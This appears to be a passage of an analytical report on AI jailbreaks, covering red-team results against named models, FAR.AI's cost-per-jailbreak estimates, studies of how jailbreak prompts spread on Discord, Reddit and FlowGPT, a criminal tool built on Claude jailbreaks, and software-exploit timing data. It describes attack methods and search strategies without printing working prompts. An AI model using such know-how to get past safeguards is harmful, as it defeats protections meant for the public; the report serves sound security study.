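Other outside testers worked mostly on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. Trajectory Labs found one method that got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox, and then needed five days to adapt it to the version of the safeguards that Anthropic launched. It spent roughly another five days using a different approach to look for a universal jailbreak and found none. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to write ransomware and failed.

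| Target | Tester | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, biology | UK institute | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a known weakness |
| Unnamed system released six months later, biology | UK institute | Over 7 hours | New universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | UK institute | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity | UK institute | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
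| Fable 5, cybersecurity | UK institute | About 2 days more | Some steps of longer tasks |
| Safeguards like Fable 5's, cybersecurity | Trajectory Labs | 5 days to adapt an earlier method | One hard task completed |
| Safeguards like Fable 5's, cybersecurity | 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success |

The institute warned that its Fable 5 testing was compressed and that it had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so these times do not show how Fable 5 compares with other models. Anthropic had expected the safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. They roughly did for complete tasks, but they held for only a few hours for single questions.

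### Dollars per jailbreak

Developers also search for jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal ones before it released GPT-5.6. Automating the search makes it possible to estimate its cost in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) did so in July 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI, using the latest flagship models of four companies.

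Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published research, public code and online communities. The blocks combine into more than 100 million different attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. All 1,500 were fixed scripts. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Such attacks are often stronger but cost much more to run.

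They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried every variant on eight requests per domain. If a variant succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. This is the looser definition, since each request was a chat question, not a long task.

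| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided variants | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per find, random search | About $58 | About $278 | None found | None found |

The average cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, the search found 63 at an average of $58 each, or about $3,700 in total. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of testing variants one at a time and stopping at the first reliable one. Depending on the domain, this was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

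These prices cover only the fees for using the model and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Of the expert's 500 variants, 77% were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones, so an attacker who knows what tends to work would need far fewer tries and pay less than these prices. The researchers graded answers on whether they were specific and relevant, not on whether they were correct, so a $58 jailbreak may produce instructions that fail.

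#### What a lower bound means

A search that finds no working variant can give only a lower bound on the average number of tries needed to find one. If 3 in every 1,000 possible variants worked against Fable 5, a random draw of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. After 1,000 randomly drawn variants fail, one can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work. An attacker drawing at random from the same pool would then need more than 330 tries on average to find one that works.

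On this reasoning, Timm and colleagues put the cost of breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at more than $14,200 in each domain. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, or the pool might contain no working variant. Grok 4.5 has the same bound for biology, but its biology safeguards may not be as strong as Fable 5's, because the bound depends on how much testing FAR.AI did before it stopped.

It also applies only to attackers who search in the same way. A skilled person who adapts to the model's replies can find a jailbreak that 1,500 fixed scripts miss. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 either, although the UK institute had developed one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may have strengthened GPT-5.5 before FAR.AI tested it, so the two results do not contradict each other.

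GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same contrast. The security company Penligent reports in an analysis of OpenAI's system card that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported and expected more to be found. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, just after OpenAI published the card on 9 July, and found none. The fixes may explain part of the difference, and FAR.AI's decision to leave out adaptive attacks may explain the rest. A zero on the leaderboard means that a model resists low-effort attacks that don't adapt. It isn't evidence that experts can't break the model.

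### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June, two weeks before it tested the newer Grok 4.5. Since the attacks and requests were the same in both tests, a new jailbreak technique can't explain a difference between the results.

Protection improved only in biology, where ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about the same or rose, and the random search found more of them overall. A single overall score would have hidden the improvement in biology.

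The higher counts do not quite fit the definition of a safety regression, because Grok 4.3 already had universal jailbreaks in those four domains and no safeguard that had previously held failed. Jailbreaks did become easier to find, which means a higher p in the earlier formula for the wait. This does not help someone who already has a working jailbreak.

The improvement in biology is somewhat uncertain because of the grading. Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against 600 human-labelled answers. In biology, the graders missed a third of the answers that people had judged to be successful jailbreaks, the highest rate for any domain. If they missed a third of every variant's successes, a variant that worked on all 72 requests would get credit for about 48, short of the 54 it needs to count as universal. Ten variants did pass on Grok 4.3, so the miss rate must have varied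 between variants, but the graders probably failed to count some effective ones.

The labelled answers also included none from Grok 4.5, so the graders may have missed more of its biology answers if it words them differently from the earlier version. Better safeguards are still the more likely explanation for the fall from ten to zero, because the graders and the threshold were the same for both versions.

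FAR.AI's comparison counts the jailbreaks that worked on each version, but it doesn't show how quickly users found them. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release, which could reveal regressions between named models but might miss unannounced changes to a model between releases.

OpenAI found a small regression in GPT-5.6 Sol. When it tested the model's refusal training on severe biology requests without the classifiers, 94.3% of responses were safe, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. The new model also refused far fewer harmless biology questions, so the regression may be a side effect of making it more useful. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 variants was a universal jailbreak of the full system in biology. The classifiers may have blocked what the weaker refusals missed, or the change may have been too small to affect these attacks.

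The next Claude models show a similar pattern. In its standard tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. This fits Franco's finding that automated jailbreaks broke Fable 5.1 more often than Fable 5. Anthropic also reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, so a universal jailbreak that is hard to find or use could be rated lower.

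## How do jailbreaks travel from their finders to other users?

Someone who finds a way past a safeguard can post it on a public forum, pass it to a few friends, sell it or keep it to themselves. That choice largely determines how many people are using the method by the time the developer reacts. Researchers have studied how jailbreaks spread mainly by collecting ones posted online. They did not try to separate standing weaknesses from regressions, so their timings show how quickly jailbreaks spread in general.

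### What people posted in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the founding measurement of how jailbreaks spread. They collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks, relying mostly on the labels users had put on their own posts. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts by hand and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

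Shen and colleagues looked for related jailbreaks by counting how many single-character edits would turn one text into another, for every pair of texts. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 groups. They call these groups "communities", though the members are texts rather than people. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and two people are very unlikely to write such similar texts of that length independently, so a match nearly always means that somebody copied. The method misses copying when someone keeps the idea but rewrites the words.

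About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts posted the prompts in each of these groups, across two of the 14 places and over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users pass on the prompts that work and drop the rest.

The researchers' own tests on GPT-3.5 only partly support the idea that more effective jailbreaks spread further. Prompts from the 11 largest groups got answers to 68.5% of forbidden questions, compared with 64.4% for a sample of 129 prompts from the other groups. The difference was greater among the best prompts. In the large groups, 27% of the tested prompts worked more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% (16 of 129) in the small ones. Effectiveness probably helped a jailbreak spread, but those 16 prompts hardly spread at all.

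Most accounts that shared jailbreaks posted only one (632 of 803). But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. If those were all separate prompts, these 3.5% of accounts supplied about 18% of the collection. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. A developer could watch a few dozen such accounts with little effort, but would miss most of the jailbreaks people post.

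### From chat groups to websites

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, with a mean lag of 23 days. The researchers measured this lag from the first post in a place they were watching, not from when someone found the jailbreak, so it is not the sharing lag. The earliest and most widespread group of jailbreaks appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants began appearing on other forums and on Discord on 9 February.

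Prompts from a group that the researchers named "Anarchy" spread much more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. People on Discord had asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection, and Shen and colleagues think the delay may have been intentional. The secrecy was fairly loose, because the researchers had found all six Discord servers through a public directory. A group that kept strangers out would not be in the data, so some people may well keep jailbreaks private for much longer than 142 days.

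Anarchy may also have pulled up the mean. The 23-day figure seems to be based on the 11 largest groups, two of which appeared on only one website and so had no lag to measure. If it is the mean of the other nine, it falls from 23 days to about 12 when Anarchy is excluded.

The usual path had changed by the end of the study. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September the websites supplied more than 75%. These later website jailbreaks all came from FlowGPT, since those from the other two websites date from June or earlier. Two of the 11 largest groups appeared only on FlowGPT. Users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model, so visitors could chat with it without copying anything. This packaging is equivalent to scripting in the life of a software flaw.

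Five of the prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time. OpenAI's update of GPT-3.5 in November 2023 stopped most of the tested prompts. If a later update weakens the safeguard that stopped an old prompt, the prompt would work again on the first day. Thousands of people might already have a copy, so nobody would have to discover or share it, and the 23-day lag would not apply.

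Shen and colleagues counted posts, and a prompt posted once may have had thousands of readers. Their data therefore can't show how many people copied a prompt, how often they used it or what they did with the answers.

### A second count, from 2025

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer but much smaller collection. Between January and May 2025, the researchers used software to monitor Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and the code-sharing site GitHub. They gathered 352 candidate prompts, of which 312 were readable and 198 remained after they removed near-duplicates.

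| Where researchers found the jailbreaks | Shen and colleagues, 2023 | Gasmi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 469 (33%) | 85 (43%) |
| Reddit | 425 (30%) | 62 (31%) |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 509 (36%) | Not covered |
| GitHub | Not covered | 36 (18%) |
| Security forums | Not covered | 15 (8%) |
| Existing datasets | 2 (under 1%) | Not covered |

Gasmi and colleagues took one snapshot and did not follow any prompt over time, so they know where their software came across a jailbreak but not where it began. Their data therefore do not establish their claim that Discord accounts for 42.9% of "first-seen" jailbreaks. The software also monitored X, but no prompts from X appear in the results. The paper's diagram shows a hypothetical route for a jailbreak, from forums to GitHub, then through Discord and Twitter to Reddit.

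The rise in Discord's share from 33% to 43% does not mean that sharing moved there, because the two teams looked in different places. Among prompts from Reddit and Discord alone, Discord's share was 52% in 2023 and 58% in 2025. The second study had only 147 such prompts, so this small increase could easily be chance.

#### Did the 2025 jailbreaks work?

Gasmi and colleagues tested their prompts on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 2.0% of attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. By source, it was highest for prompts found on Discord (2.8%) and lowest for those from GitHub (1.3%).

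The 2.0% figure is a poor guide to how often a shared jailbreak works when a user pastes it in unchanged. The researchers altered each prompt in 71 different ways before testing it, and many of the alterations may have ruined a prompt that worked as posted. Another 45% of the responses were neither clear refusals nor clear successes.

The paper also gives success rates of 11% and 17% for prompts it rates as low and moderate risk, but doesn't explain why these differ from the 2.0%. The higher rates are based on 22,152 tests, which is exactly 312 prompts times 71 alterations, so an altered prompt probably counted as a success if it worked on any of the nine models. If each altered prompt had a 2% chance of working on each model, and the results were independent, it would work on at least one about 17% of the time.

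Gasmi and colleagues appear to have tested all 312 readable prompts, including near-duplicates, instead of the 198 they describe. They report 199,368 test runs, which is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and attribute the excess over the expected 126,414 to retries after technical failures. If they did test all 312 prompts, the jailbreaks that people had copied most often counted several times in the success rates.

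The risk ratings are weaker still. Each prompt received a score from 0 to 100 that combined its potential harm, sophistication and popularity. At first, prompts scoring 42 to 47 succeeded less often than those scoring 34 to 41, the opposite of what the ratings should show. The researchers then redrew the boundaries between the risk bands, and the higher band succeeded more often. Ratings adjusted this way need to be tested on new prompts before anyone relies on them. No prompt scored above 47, and Gasmi and colleagues take this to mean that the worst jailbreaks are kept private. They may be right, but the result would be the same if the scale gave even the worst jailbreaks low scores.

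They also found that only about 17% of the alterations had a success rate above 2% on more than one family of models. In the 2023 tests, the best jailbreaks written for ChatGPT also worked 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but a jailbreak in 2025 may have been useful to fewer people than one in 2023.

### The adoption curve

Since neither study counted users, there is no measured curve of how many people take up a jailbreak. The usual model for things that people pass to one another is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because few people have the method to pass on. It speeds up as the number of users rises, and slows again when most of the people who want the method already have it. In its simplest form:

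users on day t = K / (1 + (K/s − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

K is the number of people who would use the jailbreak if they had it, s is the number who have it on day 0, and d is the initial doubling time of the number of users, in days. In an invented example, 10 people start with the jailbreak and 10,000 would eventually use it.

| Day | Users, if the number first doubles every day | Users, if it first doubles every 12 hours |
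|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 600 |
| 5 | 310 | 5,060 |
| 7 | 1,140 | 9,430 |
| 10 | 5,060 | 9,990 |
| 15 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Jailbreaks posted on a prompt-collection site spread like the one in the right-hand column. The doubling time is shorter because visitors need no invitation, can search for what they want, and on some sites can see how other users rated each prompt. A fix released on day 7 stops the slower jailbreak when about 11% of its potential users have it, but by then the faster one has reached 94%. Such sites probably also increase K, because they attract people who would never join a jailbreaking server.

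If the first users hoard a jailbreak, it spreads along the same curve but starts later. If the first ten people keep it to themselves for 109 days, the length of time Anarchy stayed off the websites, every date in the table comes 109 days later. During that time the developer has no public post to learn from, so the exposure window may be very long. Total use may still be smaller than with open spread. Ten people using a jailbreak every day for 109 days make 1,090 user-days, while a week of open spread at the slower rate makes about 1,700. Whether hoarding is worse than open spread depends on who the ten people are.

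The S-shape depends on people hearing of the method from other users. When someone with a large following posts it, thousands can hear of it at once, as they did when Musk posted his Grok picture, and the slow start disappears. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people have the jailbreak on day 0 and the number doubles every day at first, half of the 10,000 have it in just over three days instead of ten.

### Why finders share or keep quiet

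Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who announced the disputed jailbreak of Fable 5, has such a following and usually publishes jailbreaks. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny cited transparency and freedom of information as reasons to remove the restrictions on models, and argued that removing them would also make a future conflict between people and sentient AI less likely. Asked whether AI companies had been in touch, Pliny said they had been "quite impressed". Recognition may therefore also be a motive, and a finder who reports a jailbreak privately gets little of it.

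Cash rewards don't always persuade people to report jailbreaks privately. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it also opened a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in them. Pliny immediately announced a jailbreak on X instead of submitting it privately, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). Secrecy would have helped less than usual, because anyone can download gpt-oss and run it on their own machine, and OpenAI could not have fixed the copies already in circulation.

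In July 2026 Pliny did the opposite and withheld a technique said to work on all the leading models. While the technique stays private, outsiders can't check that claim, and they have no original post from which to time its spread. It is unclear whether the developers have learned how it works or whether anyone else has found it since. Withholding the technique prevents copying but not independent rediscovery. If all the leading models share the weakness, people working on any one of them might find it.

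A finder whose jailbreak works on several competing companies' models would also have to inform each company, and the first company's fix could reveal the method to users of the other models. The CERT Coordination Center has set a precedent for handling this centrally. Its single public notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covered two jailbreaks that affected several developers' services.

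Others hold jailbreaks back because early knowledge is worth money. 0DIN runs a paid disclosure programme for flaws in AI models, and its *Public Disclosures* page lists 61 published findings and 601 hidden ones. Its customers can see the hidden reports "hundreds of days" before the public, and 0DIN says vendors also use the reports to patch their systems. If vendors do act on them, this is much safer than what the Anarchy group did, because they can fix a flaw before the public learns of the method. But each additional customer with early access increases the risk that a working jailbreak will leak.

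Platforms where people share jailbreaks could slow the spread by removing posts, although readers would keep any copies they had already saved. There is little evidence of how hard the platforms try. Gasmi and colleagues credit Discord's "light moderation" with helping users to refine attacks quickly, though they did not measure it. Shen and colleagues reported their concerns to FlowGPT, and its security team began an investigation. The researchers also sent their findings to OpenAI and three other organisations behind the models they had tested, but only LMSYS had acknowledged the message by the time they submitted the paper.

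### From tutorial to product

Criminals have another reason to share jailbreaks, since a free tutorial can advertise a product they sell later. On 31 March 2026, someone using the name Trim posted six methods for getting past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus models on a Russian-language forum. By 21 June, 82 days later, Trim had returned with a commercial tool that scans websites for security flaws and has the jailbreaks built in. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the case, based on research by the security company Cato Networks.

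Trim claimed to have paid a reseller on Telegram only $4 for a grey-market key to Claude, and offered the first 50 testers free access to the finished tool. Buyers would not need to know how to jailbreak a model, or even how to write a prompt, so the tool is a more advanced form of the packaging that FlowGPT users began in 2023.

It is harder to say how many people used the tutorial or the tool. One other forum member posted a detailed technical reply confirming that the methods worked. Antipov (2026), in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, writes that the cybercriminal community had begun to test and spread the method, but this probably draws on the same research, so it is not independent confirmation. Trim's claim that one of the methods succeeded in 90% of attempts is advertising. The 82 days are how long one seller took to build a product, but some readers could have used the methods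 the day the tutorial appeared.

The same case may also include a much faster transfer. Trim advertised that one of the tool's instructions to Claude came from a leaked system prompt of Fable 5, which was released on 9 June. If that is true, the text went from a new model into a criminal product in 12 days at most. Cato's researchers think a leaked prompt helps attackers because they can work around each rule instead of guessing. But the supposed leak may have given Trim nothing new, since Anthropic publishes these prompts.

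Trim also told readers which other models to use when Claude refused. Some sellers offer unrestricted models instead of jailbreaks. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the security company Sophos found a hacking forum selling subscriptions to an AI system that has no restrictions and can produce malware. A criminal who finds that system good enough has no reason to look for a gap in the safeguards of Claude or ChatGPT. The remaining customers for jailbreaks need something only the better-protected models can do, and they have the most reason to keep a working method secret.

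## How quickly are software flaws attacked once they are known?

Nobody has recorded the dates of enough jailbreaks to tell whether people now exploit them sooner than they used to. Security companies have published such dates for ordinary software flaws for years, and news reports often exaggerate the companies' findings. The figures cover faults in code, not failed safeguards, and they don't separate flaws that an update introduced from those present at release.

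### From a programmer's mistake to a user's update

A programmer's mistake may go unnoticed for years. If the person who finds it isn't an attacker, the flaw normally becomes public through a CVE, an entry in the public register of known software vulnerabilities, and the maker issues a patch, often at the same time. In an early study by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, makers released the patch on the day of disclosure in 59% of cases, according to Google Cloud. The gap averaged about nine days, but a few slow cases raised the average, including a Windows flaw that stayed unpatched for five months.

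Users then have to install the patch, and many take weeks. ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws already known to be under attack. The share that fully patched them fell from 38% to 26%. A hosted model such as ChatGPT doesn't have this delay, because the developer can change it for everyone at once.

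Attackers may exploit a flaw before its maker issues a patch, in which case the flaw is called a zero-day, or at any time afterwards. In 2025 at least two groups attacked a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before the patch, and three more attacked it afterwards. The date of the first attack is therefore a poor guide to when most attackers arrive. Attackers also keep using old flaws. The security team at Cisco Talos reports in *The Q1 vulnerability pulse* that it still comes across flaws disclosed as long ago as 2009.

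### How an average can fall below zero

The best-known measure of attackers' speed is Mandiant's mean time to exploit. For each flaw in its sample, Mandiant counts the days from the patch to the first observed attack, then averages the counts. A flaw's count is positive if the attack followed the patch, zero if both came on the same day, and negative if the attack came first (xm4ch1ne, 2026, *The find-fix asymmetry*).

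| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* reports the figures up to early 2021, and SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* reports those for 2021 to 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports the negative figures. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) announced the estimate for 2025 and wrote that exploitation was "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

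A negative mean doesn't require most attacks to come before the patch. Suppose attackers first use five flaws at these times:

| Invented flaw | First attack, counted from the patch |
|---|---|
| A | −60 days |
| B | −20 days |
| C | +5 days |
| D | +10 days |
| E | +30 days |

The mean is (−60 − 20 + 5 + 10 + 30) / 5 = −7 days. The median, the middle value, is +5 days, and attackers used three of the five flaws only after the patch. If investigators later found that attacks on flaw A began 110 days before its patch instead of 60, the mean would drop to −17 and the median would stay at +5. Such revisions do happen. Criminals began sending extortion emails to users of Oracle's business software in September 2025, and Mandiant later found evidence that the break-ins had started by August. The mean can therefore fall because investigators find earlier attacks, even if attackers are no faster.

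In Mandiant's data for 2023, attacks began a mean of five days after the patch, but attackers had used 97 of the 138 flaws (70%) before the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The median attack must therefore have begun before the patch, and some late attacks pulled the mean above the median.

Mandiant left 15 flaws with unusually long delays out of the five-day mean, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. Including them raises the mean to 47 days, which is higher than the 32 days for 2021–22. Unless Mandiant trimmed its earlier samples in the same way, the trimming could account for the whole fall between the two studies.

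The rise in zero-days from 62% of the sample in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023 would also lower the mean, even if attackers took as long as before to exploit patched flaws. But Mandiant found that attacks on patched flaws were coming sooner as well. Of the 41 flaws that attackers first used after a patch in 2023, they had used five (12%) within a day of the patch and 12 (29%) within a week.

The series is still good evidence that when attackers exploit a flaw, they often do so before a patch is available. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days. But a flaw that nobody has attacked has no time-to-exploit figure, so the average leaves it out, however long it has been public.

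### Most severe flaws are never attacked

Rapid7, another security company, also counted severe flaws with no known attacks. Its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) covers flaws that score from 7 to 10 on CVSS, the standard ten-point severity scale. Rapid7 found confirmed exploitation of 71 such flaws published in 2024, and of 146 of the just over 18,100 published in 2025.

That means about 0.8% of severe new flaws had a confirmed attack, nearly double the share of about 0.4% the year before. This is a real increase in risk, but from a very low level. The true share is higher because some attacks go unnoticed. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* similarly puts confirmed, weaponised flaws that attackers can exploit remotely at under 1% of all CVEs.

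Rapid7 measured speed using the KEV catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. For severe flaws on the list, the median time from publication to listing fell from 8.5 days for those published in 2024 to 5.0 days for those published in 2025. The mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5.

These times end when CISA lists a flaw, which may be well after the first attack. *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025) reports that CISA added 73 flaws in the first quarter of 2025, and all but 12 already had public evidence of exploitation. A shorter median could therefore mean that CISA had become quicker at listing flaws. CISA may also have had an extra year to list the 2024 flaws. If Rapid7 counted flaws listed in that extra year, part of the fall in the mean comes from the shorter follow-up for 2025. The shorter follow-up can't explain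 the rise from 71 to 146, because it would make the 2025 count too low.

Rapid7 offers another, much less convincing sign of acceleration. A public scoring system called EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. In 2024, 338 flaws scored at least 0.7 but had no confirmed attack. In 2025 only 65 did, and Rapid7 suggests that attackers were now using such flaws almost immediately. But the group shrank by 273, while the number of severe flaws under attack rose by only 75. Most of the decline must have another cause, and the most likely one is that EPSS scores generally fell that year, so fewer flaws reached 0.7.

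### The flaws attacked by publication day

The security company VulnCheck keeps its own catalogue of exploited flaws, which is larger than CISA's. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 flaws added to it in 2025, compared with 245 added to CISA's. Of the 884, 28.96% showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published, up from 23.6% in 2024.

Garrity's own report describes the overall timing as highly consistent with 2024, and later data support that reading more than Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), which treats this rise as an acceleration. The share was 32.1% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2025* (2025), which implies about 26% for the second half. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports that it had fallen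 to 23.43% by the first half of 2026, almost exactly the 2024 level.

Over the same period, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which looks like an acceleration. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the full spread of times, which shows where the change came from.

| First evidence of exploitation, counted from CVE publication | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
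|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day, or never published | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| Over 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

The share of flaws that attackers had used within about a month of publication rose only from 38% to 39%, while the share more than a year old fell from 36% to 30%. So the median fell partly because attackers attacked fewer old flaws, not because they attacked more new ones in the first weeks.

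VulnCheck's median is many times longer than Rapid7's because it includes flaws of any age and severity. Other published figures differ just as widely. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that the average time from public disclosure to exploitation fell from 745 days to 44 over five years. These figures are all compatible with Mandiant's −7 days because each is measured from a different event or covers a different set of flaws.

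| Measure | Runs from | Runs to | Flaws included | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, mean | Patch | First observed attack | Exploited flaws | −1 to −7 days |
| Rapid7, median | CVE publication | Listing by CISA | Severe flaws that CISA later listed | 8.5 to 5.0 days |
| VulnCheck, median | CVE publication | First evidence of exploitation | Exploited flaws of any age | 120 to 80 days |

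Measuring from a CVE's publication date can make attackers look faster than they were, because a flaw can be public before it has an entry. An attack on publication day therefore isn't always a zero-day attack. Sometimes the entry comes long after the attacks. In late 2024, for example, 39 older flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress received CVEs although people already knew that attackers were using them.

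### Where the 28.3% figure comes from

Several websites report that attackers exploit 28.3% of all CVEs within 24 hours of disclosure. AlgeriaTech News and Claw Times credit the figure to Mandiant's M-Trends 2026, and FoxxeLabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* applies it to "disclosed vulnerabilities" in general. Kutscher's announcement of M-Trends 2026 doesn't include it.

The number matches one that VulnCheck published a year earlier. In the first quarter of 2025, Garrity found 159 flaws with newly public evidence of exploitation. For 45 of them (28.3%), the evidence appeared within a day of the CVE. The calculation therefore included only flaws known to have been exploited and left out the vast majority, which nobody attacked.

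Garrity's post probably contributed to the mistake, because one sentence gives the figure as a share of "vulnerabilities", though the list of findings below it correctly specifies known exploited ones. The Hacker News' *159 CVEs Exploited in Q1 2025* (2025) quoted that sentence but also gave the 45 and the 159, so a careful reader could work out that the share was of exploited vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *VulnCheck spotted 159 actively exploited vulnerabilities in first few months of 2025* (2025) opened by saying that attackers had exploited nearly a third of vulnerabilities within a day.

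Applying the 28.3% figure to every new flaw would overestimate the number attacked by publication day more than fiftyfold. The register gained about 48,000 CVEs in 2025, and 28.3% of those would be more than 13,000 flaws. VulnCheck counted 256 that attackers had used by publication day, or about 0.5% of the year's CVEs.

### Has AI made attackers faster?

The security vendor Cogent makes the most dramatic claim about AI, that it cut the time attackers needed to develop an exploit from 125.3 days in January 2025 to half a day by April 2026. Cogent based this on an analysis of 69,159 CVEs, which Montalbano reports in *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Time Drops from 125 Days to 12 Hours*. Even if the dates are right, they show that exploits appeared sooner but not that AI was the reason.

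The size of the fall may also be partly an artefact. If Cogent grouped flaws by month of publication, a study that finished before August 2026 would have missed any flaw published in April that took 125 days to exploit, and counted only those exploited sooner. A flaw published in January 2025 that took just as long would have had time to appear in the data.

In a post announcing its findings, Rapid7 (2026) makes the more modest claim that AI is an accelerant that reduces the time and skill attackers need. It doesn't measure how much of the fall from 8.5 days to 5.0 is due to AI, and its full report also credits a criminal market in which specialists break into networks and sell the access to others.

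There is better evidence that AI has increased the amount of exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025, and the number of flaws with an exploit in their first year rose by 16.5%. It linked much of the growth to AI-generated demonstration code, some of which was misleading or didn't work. The recorded date of a flaw's first exploit can therefore be too early if nobody checked that the code ran. These figures also don't show whether publishing working code leads to attacks.

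Counts of real attacks had shown no comparable jump by mid-2026. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, roughly as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. The number of new CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, so each new flaw was less likely than before to be attacked early. Cisco Talos likewise found no dramatic spike in exploited flaws in the first quarter. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the company's 2025 investigations, concluded that attackers had used AI to work more productively, including on malware, but that most successful break-ins still came from ordinary human and systemic failures.

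Garrity also checked whether attackers are more likely to exploit flaws found with AI. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall rate. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%. The comparison does not measure how quickly an attacker with AI can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

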